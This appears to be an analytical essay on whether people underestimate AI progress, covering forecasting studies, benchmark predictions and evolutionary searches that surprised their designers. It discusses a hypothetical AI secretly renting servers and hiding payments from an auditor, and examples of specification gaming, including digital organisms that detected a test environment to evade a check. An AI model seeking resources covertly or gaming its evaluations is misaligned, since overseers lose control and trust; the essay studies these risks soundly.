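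In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people guess what an AI system can do. Participants saw whether a system had answered one question correctly and said whether this changed their view of how it would do on another. Their guesses followed consistent patterns, which often did not match the models' actual abilities. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

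A made-up example shows how this can happen. A weak model can answer 20 questions out of 100, and people trust it with only ten, all of which it gets right. A stronger model can answer 80, and people are so impressed that they trust it with 50, of which it gets 45 right and five wrong. If one mistake does as much harm as 20 correct answers do good, people would have been better off with the weak model. They overestimated the stronger model on five questions and underestimated it on the 35 others it could have answered. So it can be misleading to ask whether people underestimate a system without specifying the tasks.

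The models in that experiment are now old, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's guesses to change as they got to know such systems better. But experience doesn't guarantee good judgement. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial run that year by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut the time they needed by 24% and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

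This trial is good evidence that people can overestimate the benefits of AI even while using it. It is weaker evidence that they overestimate what an AI system can do on its own, because a developer who knows a project very well may lose time explaining a task to an assistant and checking the result, even if the assistant is highly capable. The trial was also small, and its tools date from the first half of 2025.

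In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment to find out whether AI's effect on developers' speed had changed. METR's update of February 2026 calls the results unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Those who expected to gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would tend to understate the speedup. METR's *February 2026 progress report* adds that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to interpret. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

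The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the new data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers made these predictions before the random draw, so they seem to have had some idea of where AI would help.

METR's May 2026 survey asked people how much AI increased the value of their work. They estimated that AI multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. METR gives tentative reasons to think these figures are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group it examined, perhaps because they were thinking of the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains. METR's trial also found a slowdown during a period that included March 2025, though among different people.

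The forecast for 2027 may still be too low. A straight line through the first two figures would give 2.7, and growth by a constant factor would give about 3.1. The respondents may have had good reasons to expect progress to slow. But they may also have overestimated their current tools and underestimated future ones, which would fit both METR's trial and the experiments on exponential growth.

By mid-2026, large gains had become more plausible. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the period from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several economic models to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output, and all of them gave more than a twofold increase. The estimates assume that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, and others at METR disagree with them. The quality assumption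 matters because *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data on 22,000 developers in which review times and bugs grew several times faster than individual output. The slowdown of 2025 is a poor guide to what current tools can do, but it shows how wrong experienced users can be about a tool's effect on their own work.

### From growth curves to agents

The growth experiments are most relevant to AI when a capability grows exponentially. If the longest task an AI system can complete starts at one hour and doubles every six months, it will reach 64 hours after three years. A forecaster who takes only a fifth of the exponent into account will expect about 2.3 hours, which is too low by a factor of about 28.

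Even an error of that size need not change a forecast of power-seeking. The accounting system could rent extra servers under either estimate. But hiding the payments from an auditor for months might take much longer stretches of work, so the error could easily change a forecast of whether the system would manage that.

It is less clear that people would draw the right conclusion from a corrected estimate. In the coronavirus experiments, the conclusion was fairly obvious, since more infections give people more reason to keep apart. A forecast of resource-seeking also depends on the system's goals and what it can get by asking, and correcting an estimate from 2.3 hours to 64 hours tells people nothing about either.

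None of the experiments described here changed people's estimates of an agent's capability and then measured their forecasts of its subgoals. Such an experiment could first give all participants the same description of the accounting system's task, its training and the company's safeguards. One random group would then read about difficult tasks the system had completed, another would read about difficult tasks it had failed, and a control group would read an equally long history of the company. All participants would estimate how likely the system is to be able to rent servers unnoticed, how likely it is to try if it is able, and how likely it is to end up doing so.

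Researchers would need to ask about ability and willingness separately because, as Muehlhauser and Helm's point about the word "intelligence" implies, news about one can affect beliefs about the other. An essay on AI risk would be a poor way to change people's estimates in this experiment, since most of them discuss motives as well as abilities.

The experiment should also include a case in which greater capability gives no reason to expect theft. Half the participants could learn that the company approves 80% of requests for servers, and the other half that it approves 50%. With the payoffs used earlier, a system that is good at hiding the payment gains by renting secretly only at the 50% approval rate. If evidence of capability raised forecasts of secret renting by the same amount in both cases, participants would probably be reacting to general unease about AI rather than thinking through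 the system's options.

Such a study would need about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups, if individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With groups of about 60, as in the German study, it would have the same chance only if the difference were about 13 points.

To test the third claim, researchers would also have to find out what the system does. They could run it many times in an isolated copy of the company's network, with simulated servers to rent. If it secretly rented servers in 30 runs out of 100, and better information about its capability raised the average forecast from 10% to 25%, the forecast error would fall from 20 percentage points to five. If the information raised the average to 70%, the error would double to 40 points, even though the information was true.

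This test would need a range of systems, including some that rarely or never take more than they are given. If researchers used only one system and it sought resources often, any message that raised forecasts would appear to improve them. With a range, researchers could tell whether people had learned to distinguish between systems or had just become more willing to name large numbers, as Wagenaar and Timmers's students did.

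## Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

Anyone can later check a forecast of AI progress that names a result and a date, so such forecasts are a more direct test of whether people underestimate AI than experiments with number series are. Most of these forecasts are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, began a series of contests of this kind. For MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the forecasters put most of their probability on scores between 44% and 57% by June 2022, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports. Progress was faster than they expected, and some benchmark results fell in "the far right tail" of their predictions. Two accounts of the contests agree that people underestimated progress but differ on who did worst. According to *Artificial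 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts in tournaments, did worst, and they still underestimated progress in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

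From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters or experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, so that the two groups would converge on good forecasts.

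Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type, and later with the other group. They typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. It could not score forecasts for 2100 soon enough to award prizes, so it also paid people for predicting what other participants would forecast, and designed the stages to reward written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

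The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. They think this would be puzzling if participants were methodically weighing evidence, but less so if participants were trying to confirm their own views on questions where no result would embarrass them for a long time. In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

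Participants who commented on the announcement had more mundane explanations. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, and by then having little except old notes to work from. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated questions, and had wanted to set up calls instead. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A better-organised discussion might have changed more minds.

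By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
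| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a probability of 9.7% will sometimes happen, so how surprising these results are depends on how independent the four outcomes were. If they were fully independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a joint probability of about one in 32,000, and the experts' figures about one in 500. They are surely not independent, because a general improvement in language models raises all four scores. If they were as closely correlated as possible, the joint probability could be as high as that of the least likely outcome, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The true figure is somewhere in between, which is strong evidence that the superforecasters underestimated AI and moderate evidence that the experts did.

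The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the median forecasts for that year were 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts, but the machines captured only about 10,000. A general failure to imagine technological change therefore can't fully explain the errors about AI. Neither can exponential growth bias, which wouldn't lead people to expect a small industry to grow far more than it did.

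Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on such questions, so the result doesn't show that the participants should just have extended the curves for AI. Specialists in politics also had trouble beating extrapolation when they forecast changes of leader, policy changes and economic indicators, according to *Long range subjective probability* (2016).

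### Forecasts made since ChatGPT

People continued to underestimate AI progress after the tournament, which ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared the previous 18 months of progress with what people had predicted. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

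Todd's own forecasts were too low as well. In August 2025 Todd joined a panel of experts and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, and forecast AI scores on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but systems had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the top quarter of superforecasters predicted a score of 60% or more on the benchmark's hard problems by 2030.

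Todd gives two main reasons for these misses. First, in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or the older, slower trend would return, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the two. This was reasonable given the uncertainty, even though the faster trend continued. The second reason is closer to what the growth experiments found. Todd had not fully appreciated that when a score grows by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks of the first step as two percentage points will expect a score of 10% to rise to 12%, when the trend gives 20%. Todd reports making more accurate forecasts after correcting for this.

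The largest forecasting error was about research mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on a par with the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. An AI system solved one in September 2026. We would expect this error from people who put an ordinary person and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, as Yudkowsky thinks most people do, but also from people who simply thought AI was improving slowly at every level.

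Forecasts for the near future can go out of date within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round of the panel that opened on 20 April 2026. Panellists forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. In the same round, superforecasters expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2028 and experts by 2030, so superforecasters were no longer the more sceptical group.

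People who follow AI closely and expect a lot from it have made more accurate forecasts. The website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress over 2025, and 421 people took part. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

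| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
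| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because an OpenAI model raised the best score from 2% to 24% soon after the survey opened. Even so, these forecasters were almost exactly right about two of the five benchmarks, too high on one, and far too low only on Cybench. Some of them had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, since a model that does well in cybersecurity competitions may also be good at cyberattacks.

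Underestimating benchmark progress is common but not universal. People who believe in rapid progress are not necessarily good forecasters. In the survey, those who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. Enthusiasts will also look accurate in any year when progress is fast, whatever their reasons.

### Forecasters who expected too much

The best-known forecast to overestimate the pace of AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the things they could measure was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July 2026, and a month later *Q2.5 2026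 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90%. A development that takes 12 months in the scenario would take about 18 months at 65% of its pace and about 13 months at 90%.

Coding was one of the areas where progress fell short of the scenario. The best system scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's valuation also rose later than in the scenario, but its revenue was slightly ahead. The overall pace depends on how the predictions are averaged. If each prediction counts equally, instead of each category of predictions, the February data give a mean of 75% of the scenario's pace and a median of 84%. The forecasters were grading their own work and, to their credit, preferred the less flattering method of weighting categories equally.

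*AI 2027* overestimated progress, but by much less than others underestimated it. Todd forecast that systems would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. They had nearly reached that score 13 months after the forecast, at least four times the expected pace. The comparison is rough, because FrontierMath is a single benchmark on which progress was unusually fast, while the grade for *AI 2027* is an average over many measures.

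Todd also finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and estimates that one would have done fairly well by assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online scorecard, had settled five predictions by September 2026 and marked four as failures, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This is a very small sample, and the site chooses the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are likely to be extreme. But anyone who got their expectations of AI mainly from such predictions could easily have overestimated it.

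### From test scores to power

Forecasters can be badly wrong about AI systems' benchmark scores and still be right about what the systems will do elsewhere. Most of the forecasters Todd looked at correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026. Epoch AI warns that the tasks in RE-Bench are unusually "clean", with good feedback and little happening in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that current models are less productive at work because they lack some basic learning abilities.

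This fits the view of Kapoor and colleagues that human organisations will hold back AI's effects more than any lack of capability will. Revenue fits it less well. The AI Digest's readers were probably more bullish about near-term AI than almost anyone else, yet they expected only about half of the revenue that the three companies achieved. In *AI 2027*, the largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Customers presumably pay this much because the systems are useful. But doing useful work under customers' control doesn't give a system any power of its own, so revenue is only an indirect sign of what it could do against their wishes.

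Of the benchmarks in the survey, Cybench is the most relevant to the accounting system, because it tests skills similar to those needed to exploit a flaw in a cloud provider's billing. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low, so a forecaster who relied on it would probably also have underestimated the system's chance of getting servers unnoticed. It is hard to know by how much, because in a competition the organisers make sure there is a flaw to find, and no auditor checks the bill afterwards.

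The AI Digest also asked about the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The "model autonomy" rating covers abilities such as self-improvement and avoiding shutdown by human operators. The median respondent gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would raise this rating from low to medium, which it did. The median was 60% for a similar rise in the cybersecurity rating, which also happened. It was only 30% for the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks rising to high, but OpenAI made that change too. These ratings are more relevant to instrumental convergence than mathematics scores are, but they measure a model's abilities rather than its inclination to use them.

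### Accuracy and estimates of risk

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 settled questions with their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If people dismiss the dangers of AI because they underestimate it, one might expect the more accurate forecasters to have been more worried. The result therefore counts against a simple form of the second claim, that people's forecasts of danger are low mainly because they are poor judges of progress.

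It isn't strong evidence, because the accuracy scores are a crude measure of how well someone understood AI. A participant could score well by being right about hydrogen or nuclear weapons, and luck matters a lot over 38 questions. Suppose the real correlation between forecasting skill and estimates of risk is 0.3, and skill accounts for 30% of the variation in scores, with luck accounting for the rest. The expected correlation between scores and estimates of risk is then only 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16. With 169 participants, the chance of finding a statistically significant correlation would be little better than even.

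Estimates of very small risks are also unreliable. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noticed that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because they were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. Extinction is also a much more extreme outcome than the ones at issue in instrumental convergence, so someone could expect AI systems to routinely take extra computing power and still think them very unlikely to kill everyone.

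Another result from the tournament is harder to reconcile with the second claim. The participants who were most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators, so their differing levels of concern probably didn't come from different expectations about the next few years. They may still have disagreed about how capable AI would be several decades later, when it might be able to resist human control, but the short-run indicators would not show that.

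The domain experts gave more probability to rapid AI progress than the superforecasters did and were also more worried about AI, but the groups differed in other ways. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a prominent concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already worried about AI may also have followed its progress more closely.

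### The revisions of November 2026

Several people who already expected rapid progress brought their dates forward during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, and to November 2027 by August. Lifland's was still January 2030.

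In November METR published the results of three months spent inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup of this size by then was less than 4% under their most aggressive model.

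They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had reported that *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than had occurred. By November, AI's contribution to its own progress was five months ahead of the scenario, and they were trying to work out why their later model had predicted progress that was too slow.

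Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, also reports a change of mind. Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030, partly because of the METR report and AI's progress in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revisions are in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains that much of the evidence had been available for months.

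Not everyone's forecasts have moved as far. In a debate with Kokotajlo later in November (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass all human experts through an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. In the spring, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had forecast when most of the panel would agree that AI had matched strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming they ever agreed. The median forecast was 2050.

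None of these revised forecasts has been tested yet. Several were reactions to the same METR report, which covers a single company, so they are not independent. Patel notes that the doubling in that report was for well-scoped tasks. If progress on the rest of AI research is slower, the new dates could be too early.

Most of the forecasts are about skill, but one is directly about power. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This forecast will be much harder to score than one about a benchmark, because if the government is still standing in November 2027, people will disagree about whether the most capable systems lacked the ability to overthrow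 it or lacked the goal of doing so.

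## Cases in which a search found what its designers had not expected

Benchmark forecasts are about how well a system will do, but people can also fail to foresee *how* it will do it. Much of the evidence for this consists of stories about search programs that surprised their designers. The best of these are well documented, but it is harder to say what they show about optimisers in general.

### Evolved circuits

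An evolutionary algorithm scores candidate designs, makes altered copies of the better ones, and repeats the process with the copies. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used one to configure a corner of a reprogrammable chip containing 100 simple logic cells. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the input, but Thompson supplied no clock and allowed no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, whereas even the faster tone repeats only every 0.1 milliseconds. Thompson writes that "many people thought this would not be possible."

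After about 4,100 generations of 50 candidates each, the best circuit in Thompson's experiment appeared to perform its task perfectly, using only 32 of the cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They probably affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Engineers would be very unlikely to design such a circuit, because they need to understand their designs and so divide them into modules and restrict how these interact. The algorithm needed only a score for each candidate's output. Thompson, unlike the doubters, had foreseen this kind of result, since he intended the experiment to let the search use the physics of silicon freely. But even he could only suggest afterwards how some of the cells contributed.

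The number of possible configurations has 542 digits, and the algorithm tried about 250,000 in two to three weeks. It could succeed because its score rewarded partial progress. The score compared the average output voltages for the two tones, so a candidate that separated them even slightly did better than one that did not. Thompson's earlier experiments, which checked only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, failed. The successful circuit worked perfectly only within the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved. Moving it to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, though another 100 generations restored perfect performance.

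In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal, and got a radio receiver. *Radio emerges from the electronic soup* (Graham-Rowe, 2002) reports that this stunned engineers and that a long track on the circuit board had served as the antenna. The circuit could output an oscillation by picking up one that was already in the air instead of generating its own.

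Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give three conditions that made this possible. They tested the circuits in a real environment, they did not restrict each component to a fixed function, and the components responded to many kinds of stimulus. They doubt that a simulation could do the same, which seems right, because a simulated circuit can pick up radio waves only if a programmer has included them. So what a search finds depends on what it can reach as well as on how good it is. By the same reasoning, the accounting system might behave well in a simulated copy of the company only because the copy leaves out an opportunity the real company offers.

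### Meeting the test and missing the point

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from more than 50 researchers about evolutionary searches that surprised their designers. Many involve specification gaming, which means meeting the literal measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. In 1994, for example, Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their speed over the ground, hoping they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement. The first creatures to score well were tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over.

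GenProg, a program that repairs other programs, scored its candidates by how many tests they passed. Given a faulty sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a candidate's output matched target files. One candidate deleted the files, and from then on it and the other candidates all got perfect scores.

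In a 1997 student tournament for five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board, an evolved player won many games by making its first move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited the match.

The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady at first, then rose. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria randomised the inputs, but organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them still passed the test.

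Not all of these researchers underestimated the search. Someone who predicted that GenProg would pass its tests was right about the score and wrong only about how it would do so. Robert Feldt was also wrong about the score. In 1997 he evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, expecting this to take many generations, but got nearly perfect scores almost at once. The candidates applied forces so large that the simulator could not store the numbers and recorded them as zero. Feldt had underestimated how quickly the search would reach high scores, while expecting it to produce better braking software than it did.

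### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

DeepMind built AlphaGo to win at the board game Go. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and DeepMind then arranged a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, for the following March. Lee expected to win 5–0, or 4–1 at worst, according to Engadget's *Go's world champ expects Google AI to lose its big match* (2016). Almost none of the other top professionals whose predictions are collected in *Part 4: Artificial Intelligence versus Lee Sedol* (2016) believed that AlphaGo would win. In a poll on a Go forum, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), 80 of the 113 voters chose Lee, 23 chose AlphaGo, and ten thought it too close to call. AlphaGo won 4–1, a score that only 12 of the voters had picked.

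The professionals had reasons for their view, since AlphaGo had made apparent mistakes against Fan, and Fan had made mistakes that Lee was very unlikely to make. But by March those games were five months old. SmartGo's *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, an analysis from a maker of Go software, listed ways in which DeepMind could improve the program before the match, such as training one of its networks on 100 million positions instead of 30 million. Chris Maddison, a member of the AlphaGo team, told the University of Toronto writer Nina Haikara that internal tests had given the team confidence, though no one had expected so much improvement. The main error was probably to judge a program that was still improving by its old games, and avoiding that error did not require the ability to predict AlphaGo's moves.

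How much foresight a forecast shows depends on when people made it. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) shows 571 forecasters and a final probability of 98% for AlphaGo, but the question stayed open until 12 March, and AlphaGo had won the first two games by then.

AlphaGo's style of play was a surprise too. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that several of the program's moves in the second game against Lee Sedol startled the expert commentators. But the match can also serve as an example of what optimisers miss, because in the fourth game AlphaGo responded badly to Lee's 78th move, which many professionals called the "divine move". DeepMind later fixed the weakness behind that response, according to an account on the publisher O'Reilly's site.

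### Open problems in mathematics

Many able people have usually tried and failed to solve a problem that has been open for decades, so solving one is better evidence of a human blind spot than exploiting a bug in a simulator. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is arguably the most famous of these problems.

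djbinder found no support for the suspicion that AI systems are mainly good at finding counterexamples. A sceptic might suspect this because a single network can refute a claim about all networks, and a computer can often generate and check candidates by the million, whereas a proof must cover every case. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results that people had found over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a very similar share for the results that OpenAI released on 6 October, with 78 counterexamples among 372 results, or 21%.

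One of those 372 results was that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens recalls thinking such a result "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues quote another mathematician who says nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full hypothesis. Yet the proof's main contribution, besides a new technique for counting primes, is making two existing methods compatible. Roman Sauer, also writing for Proofs and Prompts, was stunned to find a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". In these examples, at least, mathematicians could recognise the ideas but had not thought of using them there. The air conditioner in Yudkowsky's story would have been much more foreign to someone in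 the eleventh century.

OpenAI's model produced its 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a rate of about 9%. Only 63% of the results were full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems. That is still remarkable for major open problems, but less impressive than a list of successes alone would suggest. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noticed that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1 to 5%.

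djbinder's count largely avoids this difficulty, because an unsolved problem counts as much in the hundred as a solved one. The hundred are not typical of hard problems, though. Much-discussed problems have large literatures for a model to draw on, and companies have more reason to spend computing power on them. The choice of list also makes a difference. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by how important language models judge them to be, and OpenAI's October release included results on 90 of them, or 18%. That figure covers a single release by one company, so it is not directly comparable with djbinder's 32%.

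### What a fair sample would need

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection. The collection cannot show how often experiments surprise researchers, because people submitted only the surprises. The 90 stories could have come from 180 experiments, half of which surprised somebody, or from 9,000, of which only 1% did. On the other hand, journals probably contain too few surprises, because researchers often treat them as a nuisance, fix the bug and publish nothing about it. Readers also tend to underestimate how surprising a trick was, because once they know how it works, they think they would have predicted it.

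Cases in which a search did worse than expected are equally relevant to whether people underestimate optimisers. Anyone who expected Thompson's earlier experiments to work, or OpenAI's model to solve most of its 4,000 problems, overestimated the search.

To get a fair sample, researchers would have to list the tasks before running any searches, fix the time and computing power for each, and publish every result. Before each run, forecasters would estimate the median score and describe the kinds of solution they expected. If they had no bias, about half the scores would beat their estimates. On 100 independent tasks, chance alone would produce 60 or more such scores only about 3% of the time, so 80 would be strong evidence of underestimation. Judges would separately decide whether each solution was of a kind the forecasters had described. Forecasters might well predict the scores accurately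 but miss the kinds of solution, just as a weak chess player can predict that Kasparov will win without being able to guess his moves.

Parts of this already exist in mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a fixed list of open problems sorted by significance, and calls the individual successes of AI systems an "existence proof" that leaves several questions unanswered. By August, according to Understanding AI, AI systems had solved three of the list's 50 problems. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems and has a "graveyard" of every failed attempt, with the reason it failed. If forecasts were collected in advance, records like these could show how often people expect too little or too much.

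A sample of cases only from mathematics, games and simulators would still be weak evidence about gaining influence in the world, because tasks in those areas have clear scores and quick trials. Thompson's algorithm took about five seconds to test each circuit. If each test had taken a day, for instance to see whether an auditor noticed a payment, 250,000 tests would have taken almost 700 years, and the auditor would have intervened long before they were finished.

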